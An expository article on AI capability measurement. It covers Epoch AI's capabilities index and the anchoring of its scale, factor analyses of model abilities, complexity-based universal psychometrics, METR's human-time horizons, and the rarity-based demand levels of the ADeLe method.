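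The scale was fixed by giving WinoGrande, a benchmark of common-sense pronoun puzzles, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. Epoch AI's public index instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. These two models were 0.84 apart on the first scale, so one unit there equals about 24 index points. The table compares the two scales for five models. Its index values come from data through December 2025 that Epoch AI published with *AI capabilities progress has sped up*.

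| Model | Ability (WinoGrande = 0) | Forecast WinoGrande score | Index value | Uncertainty interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1.60 | 83% | 125.8 | 114.6 to 132.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 1.81 | 86% | 130 | fixed by convention |
| o1 (high) | 2.28 | 91% | 142.3 | 139.9 to 143.8 |
| o3 (high) | 2.51 | 92% | 146.8 | 143.9 to 148.9 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 2.65 | 93% | 150 | fixed by convention |

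The third column shows why Epoch AI needs many benchmarks. WinoGrande barely separates o1 from GPT-5, and only harder benchmarks can place them on the scale. The intervals are wide for older models, which have fewer scores. The two reference models have no intervals because the convention fixes their values, so any uncertainty about them appears in the other models' intervals.

### How well it recovers missing scores

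Ho and colleagues tested the method by hiding a tenth of the scores, fitting the rest, and predicting the hidden ones, repeating this until they had predicted every score. The predictions accounted for 86% of the variation in the scores (R² = 0.86). The typical error was about 10 percentage points, compared with about 27 for guessing the overall average every time.

Some of that success comes from differences in difficulty between benchmarks, so a stricter test is how well the forecasts separate models that took the same benchmark. On that test, the average R² was 0.71 for benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 for those with more than 40, though these figures include scores already used in the fit.

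The method is least reliable on the newest and hardest benchmarks. Most models score close to zero on them, where the curve is nearly flat, and Ho and colleagues believe their difficulty estimates for these benchmarks are too high as a result. Like item-level models, the method cannot forecast results on a benchmark that no model has taken. It also gives every item within a benchmark the same forecast.

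### Does the index have equal steps?

Epoch AI says individual index values are meaningless on their own, but it treats the scale as linear, so a jump from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. A good fit alone does not establish that the index is an interval scale in this sense. Ho and colleagues forecast the hidden scores equally well, with an R² of 0.87, when they replaced the S-shaped curve with a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%. The scores therefore do not show which curve is right, and each curve spaces the models somewhat differently.

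The spacing matters for one of Epoch AI's main findings, that the best score grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before. In simulations with no acceleration, the method Ho and colleagues used still produced a false detection 38% of the time on average. They recommend treating a detection as a reason to investigate further. Data from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, support the finding but show a smaller acceleration in the same year. METR measures how long people take to do the tasks that a model can complete at a given success rate.

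### Latest values

By autumn 2026 the best models were far above both reference points. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, put GPT-6 Astra at 166, Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 162. On October 23, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put Gemini 4 Argon at 166, tied with Claude Fable 5.1, and placed Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra together at the top. So Claude Fable 5.1 had risen two points, and GPT-6 Astra had risen above 166, since it was now ahead of Gemini 4 Argon.

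A model's published value can change when testers add scores for it, when new models or benchmarks enter the joint fit, or when the method changes. Epoch AI warns that new models and benchmarks may shift values slightly even for models whose data have not changed. Seven new benchmarks joined the index in the summer, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) of July 8. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, introduced a version of the method meant to give better-justified uncertainty estimates and direct comparisons between models.

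Pinning two models to 130 and 150 removes any shift or stretch that affects the whole scale, but models can still move relative to one another, and pinning can enlarge those movements at the top. If new data shrank the estimated gap between the two reference models by 10%, a model at 166 would move to about 168 even though the model itself had not changed.

Small leads therefore deserve caution. ProPakistani, a news site, reported in mid-2026 that Claude Fable 5 had overtaken GPT-5.5 Pro for first place by one point. At the end of 2025, the intervals for the top models were typically four to eight points wide.

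### Anthropic's private version

Anthropic used its own version of the index in the Claude Mythos Preview system card, which describes the model's abilities and risks. *Epoch AI*, an entry in an unofficial online summary of the card, reports that this version uses about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal.

The entry also cautions that Anthropic's values are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's, because few scores connect the internal data to the external data. As with linking any two tests, if only a handful of models have been run on both sets of benchmarks, those models alone determine how the two sets line up, and one unusual result among them can shift every benchmark in one set. Outside readers also cannot redo the fit without the private scores. A developer can still use such an index to compare its own successive models if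 it refits them all together.

### Calibrating with few models

A test publisher can calibrate items on thousands of people, but AI evaluators have at most a few hundred models. This shortage affects difficulty estimates more than ability estimates, because each model answers many items but only a few models answer each item. In the Rasch model, the best possible standard error for an item's difficulty is about 2 divided by the square root of the number of test takers. That comes to 0.06 with 1,000 test takers, 0.2 with 100 and 0.5 with 17.

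Cong and colleagues obtained results close to this when they studied 17 language models as graders of students' answers. They simulated new data from their fitted model and estimated the abilities and difficulties again, with a typical error of about 0.03 for the abilities and 0.5 for the difficulties. In the real data, abilities estimated from two halves of the answers correlated at 0.99, while difficulties estimated from two halves of the language models correlated at 0.79.

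If a model's true chance of success on an item is 50%, an error of 0.5 in the item's estimated difficulty could shift the forecast to 38% or 62%. In a score over hundreds of items, many of these errors cancel out.

Takayama and Shimizu cite a 2026 simulation study by Jiang and colleagues that identified two challenges for reliable evaluation. There are too few models, and their abilities often don't follow the bell curve that common estimation methods assume. Real models are bunched together at the top. In Ho and colleagues' data, the ten best were within about 0.2 units of each other.

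Asking each model the same question many times reduces the noise in its answers but does not solve the shortage of test takers, because it adds no independent ones. Takayama and Shimizu's fractional-response method extracts more information from each answer by using recorded probabilities and right-or-wrong answers in a joint estimation. For example, one model might give the right option a probability of 40% and another 95%. If both chose that option, a record of right and wrong answers would treat them as equal.

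In the simulations, adding models with recorded probabilities improved the item estimates more efficiently than adding models with only right-or-wrong records. Adding noisy right-or-wrong records to an already precise set of probabilities sometimes increased the error when both had equal weight.

The method is less useful for many of the newest models. A model that reasons at length before answering has no single probability for the right option that testers can read directly, and some developers do not release probabilities at all.

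### How many abilities do the data show?

Ho and colleagues assume that one number describes a model. They concede that this is not strictly true, and more precise estimates would not fix the problem. Other researchers have used factor analysis to estimate from the data how many numbers are needed. This technique looks for a few hidden variables, called factors, that would explain why scores on different tests rise and fall together across systems.

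Studies have found different numbers of factors underlying model performance. Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and found three factors, which they interpreted as reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. Ilić (2023) found one factor, which accounted for about 85% of the variation in model performance on two public leaderboards. Ilić and Gignac (2024) also found a strong general factor across 591 models and 12 tests.

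Burnham (2025) applied a related technique, principal components analysis, to essentially the same benchmark data that Ho and colleagues used. According to Ho and colleagues, two components explained most of the variation. The larger one corresponds roughly to general capability. Burnham called the other "Claudiness" because it describes a pattern common among Claude models, which were strong at coding but weak at vision and mathematics.

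Part of the disagreement may come from the studies using different tests, but the choice of models can change the number of factors found even when the tests stay the same. For example, suppose four models have reasoning levels of 1, 2, 3 and 4 and matching knowledge levels. The two abilities are perfectly correlated, so a factor analysis finds one factor. If two more models are included, one with reasoning 4 and knowledge 1 and the other with reasoning 1 and knowledge 4, the correlation falls from 1 to 0.05 and the analysis finds two factors.

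An ability that every model has to the same degree also doesn't appear in a factor analysis, which uses only the differences between models. If all the models read English perfectly, reading contributes the same amount to every model's score, even though almost every item requires it. An ability that no model has yet is missing for the same reason. Every model fails the items that require it, so those items have identical scores and no correlation with anything else.

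The main objection to calling factors the abilities of AI systems is that the population of models is small, changes every few months, and is shaped by a few companies. The Claudiness component, for example, depends on one company's training choices. If other developers copied those choices, the component could shrink or disappear while Claude models remained as good at coding as before. Large public leaderboards help less than their size suggests, because many entries are modified versions of the same few models.

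Epoch AI's separate indices for mathematics and software engineering have the same limitation. Lee gave GPT-6 Astra 170 for mathematics and 164 for software engineering, and gave Claude Fable 5.1 167 for software engineering. Epoch AI scales each index to the general one, so a mathematics value of 170 means the performance on mathematics benchmarks expected of a model whose general value is 170. The six-point gap between GPT-6 Astra's two values therefore shows only that it leans towards mathematics compared with other models, not that it is better at mathematics than at software engineering. If every model were poor at software engineering, the index would not show it.

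### What one number gets right

Defenders of a single index can reply that a strong general factor is an empirical finding. If skill at coding were unrelated to skill at science questions, one number per model could not have recovered hidden scores with an R² of 0.86.

The combined ability estimates also predict METR's time horizons, which were not used to compute them. Ho and colleagues fitted a line between the two measures for about 60% of the models that had both, and tested it on the rest, where the R² was 0.85. When they did the same with each of the 18 individual benchmarks that had enough data, the median R² was 0.62. Six of these benchmarks had a higher R² than the combined estimates, but none of the six had more than 13 data points.

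The overall trend also doesn't depend much on which benchmarks are used. When Ho and colleagues dropped benchmarks at random 100 times, the median rate of progress was 0.54 units a year, compared with 0.55 for the full set. In 95% of the runs, the rate was between 0.43 and 0.64. Changing the anchor benchmark made little difference to the estimates.

This is good evidence that a single index works for tracking the frontier or comparing models that share no benchmarks. The objection about populations matters little for these uses, because someone who wants to rank this year's general-purpose language models is asking about the same population the table covers. The index is much less useful for describing what a particular model can do. Epoch AI warns that highly specialized models may get low values even if they are very capable in their own field. Even among general models, Ho and colleagues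 found forecast errors in both directions. Claude models did better than forecast on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which tests whether models can tell where a photograph was taken.

A high value also doesn't show that a model has reached any particular standard. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard expected of an employee.

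The assumption of one general ability fails more clearly when the data include people as well as models. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, a LessWrong post, points out that most people get nearly everything right on tests of abstract reasoning such as ARC-AGI but are close to guessing on the science questions in GPQA, while many models show the opposite pattern. If each test taker has one ability and expected scores always rise with ability, whoever is ahead on one benchmark must be ahead on all of them, so no single index can reproduce both rankings. The post therefore fits four abilities and includes groups of people as test takers.

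## What can anchor a scale besides other AI systems?

Epoch AI anchors its index to two of the models it measures, so its values mean little to readers who don't know those models. An anchor outside AI systems could make the numbers meaningful without that knowledge. Researchers have tried using the computation needed to find an answer, the time people need for a task, and the share of people who can do it.

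### Computation

A scale for every kind of mind has no obvious group to take its averages from. Hernández-Orallo, Dowe and Hernández-Lloreda took up this problem in 2014 under the name universal psychometrics, the measurement of abilities in anything that interacts with its surroundings, including people, animals, programs and groups acting together. An IQ score compares a person with other people of a similar age, but nobody can draw a fair sample of all possible machines, because anyone can write many more at any time. Comparative psychologists face a milder version of the problem. As an article in The Conversation points out, they have to test human children and adult dogs without treating humans as the baseline.

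Universal psychometrics derives an item's difficulty from the item itself. Its main tool is Kt, a measure that the computer scientist Leonid Levin introduced in the 1970s. Each program that produces a given answer gets a score, which is its length in bits plus the base-2 logarithm of the number of steps it runs. The answer's Kt is the lowest of these scores.

Suppose a 20-bit program produces the answer to a puzzle in 1,024 steps. Adding the program's length in bits to the base-2 logarithm of its step count gives 20 + 10 = 30. A program that stores the answer might run for only 8 steps but need 45 bits, for a total of 48. If no program has a total below 30, the Kt is 30.

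The logarithm reflects how much computation it takes to find a program from scratch. Levin described a search that runs all programs side by side and halves a program's share of the running time for every extra bit of length. The search reaches a program of length L that runs for T steps after about 2^L × T steps, which is 2 raised to the power of that program's total, L + log₂ T. A Kt of 30 therefore corresponds to about a billion steps of search, and a Kt of 31 to about two billion. The unit is a doubling of search effort, and it doesn't depend on any test taker.

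Around 2000, Hernández-Orallo used a variant of Kt to build the C-test, whose items are letter series like those in IQ tests. The series a, d, g, j continues with m and has a complexity of 9. The series a, a, z, c, y, e, x has a complexity of 12. It alternates between two patterns, one that moves back one letter at a time and one that moves forward two, so the next letter is g. Any letter could come next, since some program continues the series that way, so the C-test includes only series whose simplest explanation is clearly simpler than any explanation that leads to a different letter. People's scores on the test correlated with their scores on a conventional IQ test.

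Legg and Hutter, in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), used complexity differently. They defined an agent's intelligence as a weighted sum, over all computable environments, of the reward that the agent can expect in each:

intelligence = sum over environments of 2^(−K) × expected reward

K is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment. One environment with a K of 10 counts as much as 1,024 environments with a K of 20.

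The result is a single number with the same faults as any other average. The weights also depend on how complicated an environment is to describe, not on how hard it is to do well there. The rules of chess fit in a short program, but no short and fast program plays chess well. An environment with a long, complicated description is trivial if it rewards every action equally. The C-test measures the complexity of the solution instead, so a tester can find the complexity at which a system starts to fail, as an ability scale requires. Kt is also more practical than K, because a computer can calculate Kt given enough time, while no program can calculate K in general.

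*Measuring universal intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo and Dowe, 2010) presents an "anytime" test that adjusts its difficulty to the examinee and gives a provisional score whenever it is stopped. The paper notes that evaluation is harder the less the tester knows about the examinee. A dog, a swarm of robots and a chess program need different speeds, rewards and ways of responding. *On the universality of cognitive tests* (Dowe and Hernández-Orallo, 2013) concludes that a more universal test has to try many such settings and take the subject's best result.

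One experiment with IQ tests gives reason for caution. Sanghi and Dowe (2003) wrote a program of fewer than a thousand lines that handled common types of IQ question. It scored close to the human average across a range of published tests, though it could do nothing else. *IQ tests are not for machines, yet* (Dowe and Hernández-Orallo, 2012) cited this kind of result in reply to the psychologist Douglas Detterman, who had challenged AI researchers to try their systems on IQ tests. An IQ test works for people because someone who is good at letter series is usually good at much else, but this need not be true of a program. The C-test has the same weakness. A program that only searches for short patterns should do well on it, because Kt measures the effort of that search.

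Insa-Cabrera and colleagues (2011) gave a test from the universal tradition to people and to a simple agent that used Q-learning, a basic method for learning from rewards which action works best in each situation. The agent scored about as well as the people did, although people can do far more. This result led the researchers to question how such tests choose environments. If a test favours simple environments, people can make little use of what they know about the world.

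Kt also depends on the programming language. The series a, d, g, j is simpler in a language with a built-in instruction for "next letter" than in one without. Switching languages changes program length by at most a fixed number of bits, but for a puzzle of complexity 9 that number can be larger than the score itself. Kt also has little to do with how hard factual questions are. The best program for printing "Canberra" may just store the word, so its Kt depends on the spelling and not on how many people know Australia's capital. Computation is therefore a good anchor for abstract pattern puzzles but a poor one for most of what AI benchmarks contain.

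### Human time

METR's time horizon, which Kwa and colleagues introduced in March 2025, measures tasks in human working time, a unit that needs no theory. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task that it has an even chance of completing. This is not the time the model itself spends. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, AI agents typically finish the tasks they complete several times faster than people do.

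METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt each task. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agent. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so times of 30 and 120 minutes give 60. METR then runs the model about six times on every task and fits an S-shaped curve:

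log-odds of success = a − b × log2(human minutes)

With a = 3 and b = 0.6, the log-odds are zero at 32 minutes, which is the 50% horizon. The model has a 77% chance of success on an 8-minute task and a 23% chance on a 128-minute task, and its 80% horizon is about six and a half minutes. The curve follows the item response formula, with the logarithm of the time a human needs in place of an estimated difficulty. METR fits each model's curve separately, so testing a new model doesn't change the other models' horizons.

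The time horizons have grown quickly. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) puts GPT-4 at 4 minutes, and METR puts GPT-5 at about 2 hours and 17 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later. In January Cotra, who now works at METR, had forecast 24 hours for the end of 2026, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on November 20. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), a report on that update, puts GPT-6 Astra at about a human working week and the doubling time at roughly 3.6 months.

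The most recent values are also the least certain, because few tasks are long enough to challenge the best models. In January METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take people eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. It had timed people on only 5 of those 31 and used estimates for the rest. The 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart with a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The suite behind the November update includes much longer tasks, but Faisal notes that most of its human times are estimates too.

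Near the top of the range, the choice of curve matters as much as the data. A few failures on very easy tasks flatten the standard curve, which raises a model's 50% horizon and lowers its 80% horizon. METR (2026) calculated in a March note that other reasonable curves would cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%. Correcting one modelling mistake had already lowered recent 50% horizons by up to 20%, according to the same note.

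The human times are also uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a LessWrong post, points out that METR's averages leave out people who tried a task and failed. Counting them lengthens the task times and raises the horizons by 28 to 47%. A consistent error as large as the typical difference between two people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, since an error that affects all tasks alike shifts the whole trend without changing its slope. If METR gave harder tasks to stronger people, long tasks would look shorter than they are, which could change the slope. ErnestScribbler could not test for this bias.

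Nguyen and Fithian tested the assumption that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty for an AI system. They replaced the straight line in METR's formula with a flexible curve, which they estimated from 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, and rose steadily elsewhere. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. When they tested both versions on groups of related tasks left out of the fit, the curve's predictions were more accurate than the straight line's on all 12 of their measures.

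Minutes have a true zero and equal steps, but this finding shows that ability measured in minutes does not. A model with a two-hour time horizon is not twice as able as one with a one-hour horizon, and how much a doubling matters depends on where on the scale it happens.

Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each system's ability as a plain item response number, without converting it into time. After rescaling, these numbers were almost identical to METR's horizons, and closer to them than the horizons Nguyen and Fithian got from their own better-fitting curve. METR's chart may therefore show a general ability labeled in minutes. If so, the trend still holds, but a claim such as "this model can do four-hour tasks" is less secure.

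Even a perfect conversion would leave out most of what decides success on a particular task. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across systems, with repeated runs of one system on one task all having the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if success depended only on the system and the task's length. Something besides length separates the tasks a system always completes from those it never does, and rating tasks on several demands might capture it.

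Human time also works as an anchor in only some fields. Nguyen and Fithian cite a METR study of video tasks and a 2026 study of a broad range of paid work. Both found that human time predicted AI success only weakly. METR's tasks are self-contained and have answers that a program can check. METR says its horizons correspond to what a new hire or a freelancer with little background, rather than an experienced employee, could do in that time. For the November update, METR added tasks that call for judgment, such as designing an evaluation that METR could use. Faisal reports that none of the AI-designed evaluations was good enough to use.

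Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared forecasts based on METR's chart with data from OpenAI and Google on the work their staff give to AI. According to Faisal's summary, the time horizons on this internal work at 80% reliability were about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and about nine minutes at Google. The estimates based on METR's chart were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Some of the gap may come from how Naam converted Epoch index values into time horizons to get those estimates, but even a threefold error in the conversion would leave a gap of more than tenfold. OpenAI also says that its models do worse on tasks from its employees than on METR's original tasks.

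A time anchor also needs a human completion time for every task, while Epoch AI's index can include any benchmark that enough models have taken. According to Nguyen and Fithian, the Epoch index covers more benchmarks, but METR's chart is easier to interpret.

### Human rarity

Zhou and colleagues tie the levels of their demand scales to how rare success is among people. An item is at level l when a random sample of 10^l people has a 95% chance of including at least one who succeeds. If a share p of people can do the item, the chance that nobody in the sample succeeds is (1 − p) multiplied by itself 10^l times. Setting that chance to 5% gives

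p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10^l)

| Level | Sample size | Share of people who succeed | Roughly one person in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 95% | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 26% | 4 |
| 2 | 100 | 3% | 34 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 0.3% | 330 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 0.03% | 3,300 |
| 5 | 100,000 | 0.003% | 33,000 |

From level 2 upwards, the sample contains about three successful people on average, and each further level makes success ten times rarer.

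The definition is a guide for writing rubrics. Nobody runs the experiment for each item, and at high levels nobody could, because seeing ten successes on a level-5 item would take about 330,000 people. Raters instead compare an item with a written description of each level and three example items, so the numbers in the table are only as accurate as the descriptions.

The level also depends on who counts as "people". Suppose 1% of adults have a chemistry degree, 30% of those graduates can answer a certain question, and nobody else can. The success rate is 0.3% among all adults, which is level 3, but 30% among chemistry graduates, which is about level 0.9. Levels on different scales, from quantitative reasoning to knowledge of the natural sciences, can mean the same thing only if every scale uses the same population, and people at large are a more natural choice than any group of specialists.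 Somebody still has to decide whether to include children and people who cannot read the language of the question.

The percentile levels of Morris and colleagues use the other kind of group, adults who have the relevant skill. If the two groups were the same, Competent (50th percentile) would correspond to about level 0.6, the level of an item that only the top half of the group can solve. Expert (90th percentile) would correspond to about 1.5 and Exceptional (99th percentile) to about 2.5. Success becomes five times rarer from Competent to Expert and ten times rarer from Expert to Exceptional, whereas every whole step in the rarity definition is tenfold. Because the groups differ, an Expert system in chemistry could be far above level 1.5 on a scale based on all adults.

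How rarely people solve an item depends on all the abilities it requires, while a demand level rates only one. Very few people would solve a simple sum written in an obscure language, but the sum demands almost no quantitative reasoning. Defining a level by rarity therefore works cleanly only when almost everybody meets the item's other demands. For other items, the rater has to imagine how rare success would be if it depended on one ability alone. A level based on what people find hard may also not mean the same for a machine.

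The rarity definition does not give the ratio scale that Zhou and colleagues want, because its zero depends on the choice of a 95% chance. If the sample needed only a 50% chance of containing a successful person, every item's level would drop by about 0.64. Items at levels 2 and 4 would move to 1.36 and 3.36, making the second about two and a half times as demanding as the first instead of twice. The gap between them would still be 2. Because changing the threshold preserves differences but not ratios, the definition gives an interval scale.

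The zero also changes meaning, from "no demand" in the rubrics to "95% of people succeed" under the rarity definition. Plenty of items that require a little reasoning are that easy. An item that 99.9% of people can solve would have a negative level, about −0.4.

Equal steps in rarity are not necessarily equal steps in demand, and the same was true of time. Moving from a level that one person in 34 reaches to a level that one in 330 reaches might take a small increase in reasoning if many people are bunched just below the requirement, and a large one if few are. The logarithm gives each step a fixed, clear meaning, which named levels lack, but that meaning concerns how ability is distributed among people.

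Anchoring a scale to human performance limits how high it can go, although Zhou and colleagues present their scales as open-ended, with no top level for AI to surpass. A level-10 item would require a sample of ten billion people, more than are alive, and an item that no living person can solve has no level under their definition. The Superhuman level in the scheme of Morris and colleagues has the same limit. Measures of computation don't, because a harder pattern puzzle has a higher Kt whether or not anybody can solve it.

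## How do ratings of tasks become an ability profile?

Zhou and colleagues built a method called ADeLe (Annotated Demand Levels) around their rarity-based levels. They released it as a preprint in March 2025 and published it in *Nature* in April 2026. A language model rates how much each test item demands of 18 abilities. Testers then run an AI system on the rated items and estimate its level on each of the 18 scales. They use only that system's answers, so testing other systems does not change its profile.

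### The 18 scales

Zhou and colleagues chose their abilities in advance, whereas factor analysis looks for abilities in the data. They began with a list of 14 general abilities that draws on human psychology, animal research, and AI. Tolan and colleagues had earlier used the same list to record whether a task needs each ability. Zhou and colleagues kept the seven abilities that apply to text, dropped others such as auditory processing, and split some of the seven to make 11 cognitive scales. For example, they separated comprehension from expression because some tasks require a system to understand a text but not to write one. They added five scales for knowledge and two for features that make an item harder without requiring more thought or knowledge.

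| Group | Scale | What it rates |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive | Attention and scan | finding particular elements in a body of information |
| | Verbal comprehension | understanding texts and ideas |
| | Verbal expression | putting ideas into words |
| | Conceptualisation, learning and abstraction | forming concepts, drawing analogies, generalising from examples |
| | Identifying relevant information | recognising what helps to solve the task |
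| | Critical thinking processes | monitoring several lines of thought |
| | Calibrating knowns and unknowns | recognising the limits of one's own knowledge |
| | Mind modelling and social cognition | working out what others believe, want and feel |
| | Logical reasoning | applying rules and steps to premises |
| | Quantitative reasoning | working with numbers and quantities |
| | Spatio-physical reasoning | understanding spatial relations and physical interactions |
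| Knowledge | Applied sciences | medicine, law, education, engineering |
| | Everyday knowledge | what most people in a society pick up from daily life |
| | Formal sciences | mathematics, logic, computer science |
| | Natural sciences | physics, chemistry, biology |
| | Social sciences and humanities | history, psychology, literature |
| Extraneous | Atypicality | how unlikely it is that the item has appeared elsewhere |
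| | Volume | how long a fully competent person needs, on a logarithmic scale |

Atypicality is on the list because a system may have memorised a common question during training, which would make it look more able than it is. Volume accounts for items like the exercise with ten simple additions, where small chances of error accumulate. The ADeLe Team points out that METR's time horizon, which appeared a few weeks after the preprint, resembles the Volume scale.

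Each rubric describes six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (very high). *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions*, a LessWrong post from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, quotes examples from the rubric for spatio-physical reasoning. Copying text from one document to another is level 0, and predicting where a thrown ball will land in a mild wind is level 3. Level 5 includes writing technical instructions for assembling a complex mechanical device, which requires three-dimensional reasoning about how the parts fit together. In most of the knowledge rubrics, level 1 is what people learn in elementary school, level 2 in middle school, level 3 in high school, level 4 as undergraduates, and level 5 in graduate school or beyond.

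The top level means "5 or above", so a question for first-year doctoral students and an unsolved research problem can get the same rating.

Unguessability is a separate score from 0 to 100 that gives the percentage chance that a guess will fail. A question with four options scores 75, one with ten options scores 90, and a good open-ended question scores close to 100. According to ADeLe's project page, a program calculates the score from the number of options, so it needs no rubric. Ability profiles exclude it because it describes the form of the question rather than an ability.

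### Rating the items

Zhou and colleagues collected items mainly from benchmarks presented at leading AI conferences in 2024. They included a benchmark only if GPT-4-level models got less than 75% of it right, an automatic grader could mark the answers, and any multiple-choice questions had at least four options. They sampled at most 500 items from each task, for a total of 21,996.

GPT-4o then screened these items for wrong answer keys, subjective questions and ambiguous wording. Zhou and colleagues removed every item that received the worst score on any of the three, about 16% of the total. A human reviewer checked 50 of the items that GPT-4o had flagged for a wrong answer key, agreed with GPT-4o on 32%, disagreed on 6% and could not decide on the rest. Further checks left 16,108 items from 63 tasks and 20 benchmarks. About a third come from MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU.

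GPT-4o rated each item against one rubric at a time, reasoning step by step before giving a whole number from 0 to 5. Repeating this for all 18 rubrics produced 289,944 ratings, which mostly matched those of human raters. *Recent progress on the science of evaluations*, a post by one of the paper's co-authors, explains that the ratings are cheap because the rater only has to judge how hard a task is, not do it.

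The testers then ran 15 language models on every item. Six came from OpenAI, five were Meta's Llama models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, and four were Qwen models trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. The models' accuracy ranged from 10% for OpenAI's old Babbage-002 to 84% for o1.

### Dominant slices

Almost every item makes several demands at once, so a wrong answer does not show which ability fell short. Measuring success at every combination of levels would solve this, but with 19 scores of six levels each, it would take more than 600 trillion kinds of item. Using only items that demand a single ability would also solve it, but very few of these pure items exist.

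Zhou and colleagues compromised by using what they call dominant slices. The slice for a given scale and level contains the items rated at that level on that scale and no higher on any other. They illustrate the rule with three items that all have a rating of 2 for identifying relevant information. A question about population has no rating above 2, so it belongs to the level-2 slice for that scale. A question about a Baron Todd has a 3 for attention, so it belongs instead to the level-3 slice of every scale on which it has a 3. A medical question about a 58-year-old man has a 5 for applied sciences, so it belongs instead to the level-5 slice for applied sciences.

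Each scale has up to five points, one for each level from 1 to 5, showing the share of items at that level the system got right. Level 0 has no point because an item would have to demand nothing at all to qualify. The testers then fit an S-shaped curve that falls as demand rises. Levels with at least 100 items count equally in the fit, and levels with fewer items count for proportionally less. Zhou and colleagues also add an imaginary point at level 20, where they assume success is zero, and give it half the total weight.

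Ability is the area under the curve to the right of zero. The reason is easiest to see with a system that always succeeds up to level 4 and always fails beyond it. Its curve encloses a rectangle 4 levels wide and 1 high, so the area is 4. Real curves fall gradually, but they lose about as much area before the 50% point as they gain after it, so the area still equals the level at which the system succeeds half the time. For a curve with a given slope and midpoint, the exact formula is

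area = ln(1 + exp(slope × midpoint)) / slope

With a slope of 1 and a midpoint of 4.3, the area is 4.31. The area and the midpoint differ more for very weak systems. If the midpoint is −1, the system has only a 27% chance of success at level 0 and doesn't reach 50% at any level on the scale, but the area is still positive, at 0.31. Zhou and colleagues prefer the area because it can't be negative, and a negative score would make no sense on a scale with a true zero. They interpret a low chance of success at level 0 as poor basic reliability, since early models often failed to follow even simple instructions.

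### One model on one scale

Zhou and colleagues illustrate the method with Llama 3.1 405B on knowledge of the natural sciences. The dominant slices for this scale contain 3,785 of the 16,108 items, with none at level 1, 57 at level 2, 663 at level 3, 2,366 at level 4 and 699 at level 5. The model got 62% of these items right, and the fitted curve gives it an ability of 4.3.

Suppose someone makes the test harder by including each level-5 item 500 times. The test now has almost 350,000 items at level 5 and about 3,000 others, so the model's average score falls to roughly its success rate at level 5, which is below 40%. Its ability remains 4.3, because its success rate at each level is unchanged and the fit doesn't give a level more weight for having more items.

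The estimated ability does not depend on how many items each level has, but it does depend on what those items are like. *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions* compares an item at level 5 in reasoning and no higher than 2 on anything else with an item at level 5 on every scale. The second is surely harder, but both count as level 5 for reasoning. Suppose that a system solves 60% of the narrow items and 20% of the broad ones. Its success rate at level 5 is 40% if the battery has equal numbers of each at that level, and 56% if nine in ten are narrow. The two batteries would give different ability estimates for the same system under the same rubrics. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates depend on how the demands correlate within the battery, and that calibration may be worse the less pure the items are.

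The same post describes a problem with systems whose abilities are uneven. For example, a system with an ability of 6 in formal sciences and 1 in natural sciences will probably fail an item at level 4 in formal sciences and level 3 in natural sciences because of the natural science. The dominant-slice rule counts that failure against the system's formal science ability and leaves it out of the data on natural science.

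Abilities estimated this way depend on the battery but not on other systems. The dependence seems modest when the mix of demands stays similar. Zhou and colleagues made a smaller battery, ADeLe-Light, by finding items whose ratings were nearly identical to those of their ten closest neighbours and deleting 90% of them at random. The 6,179 remaining items gave the 15 models profiles close to the originals. The deletions kept the overall distribution of demands similar, so this doesn't test a battery with a different mix.

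### Abilities above level 5

The method works least well for the most capable systems. An ability above 5 means that the system solves more than half of the hardest items available, so researchers have to extrapolate from the fitted curve to estimate the level at which it would fail more often than not.

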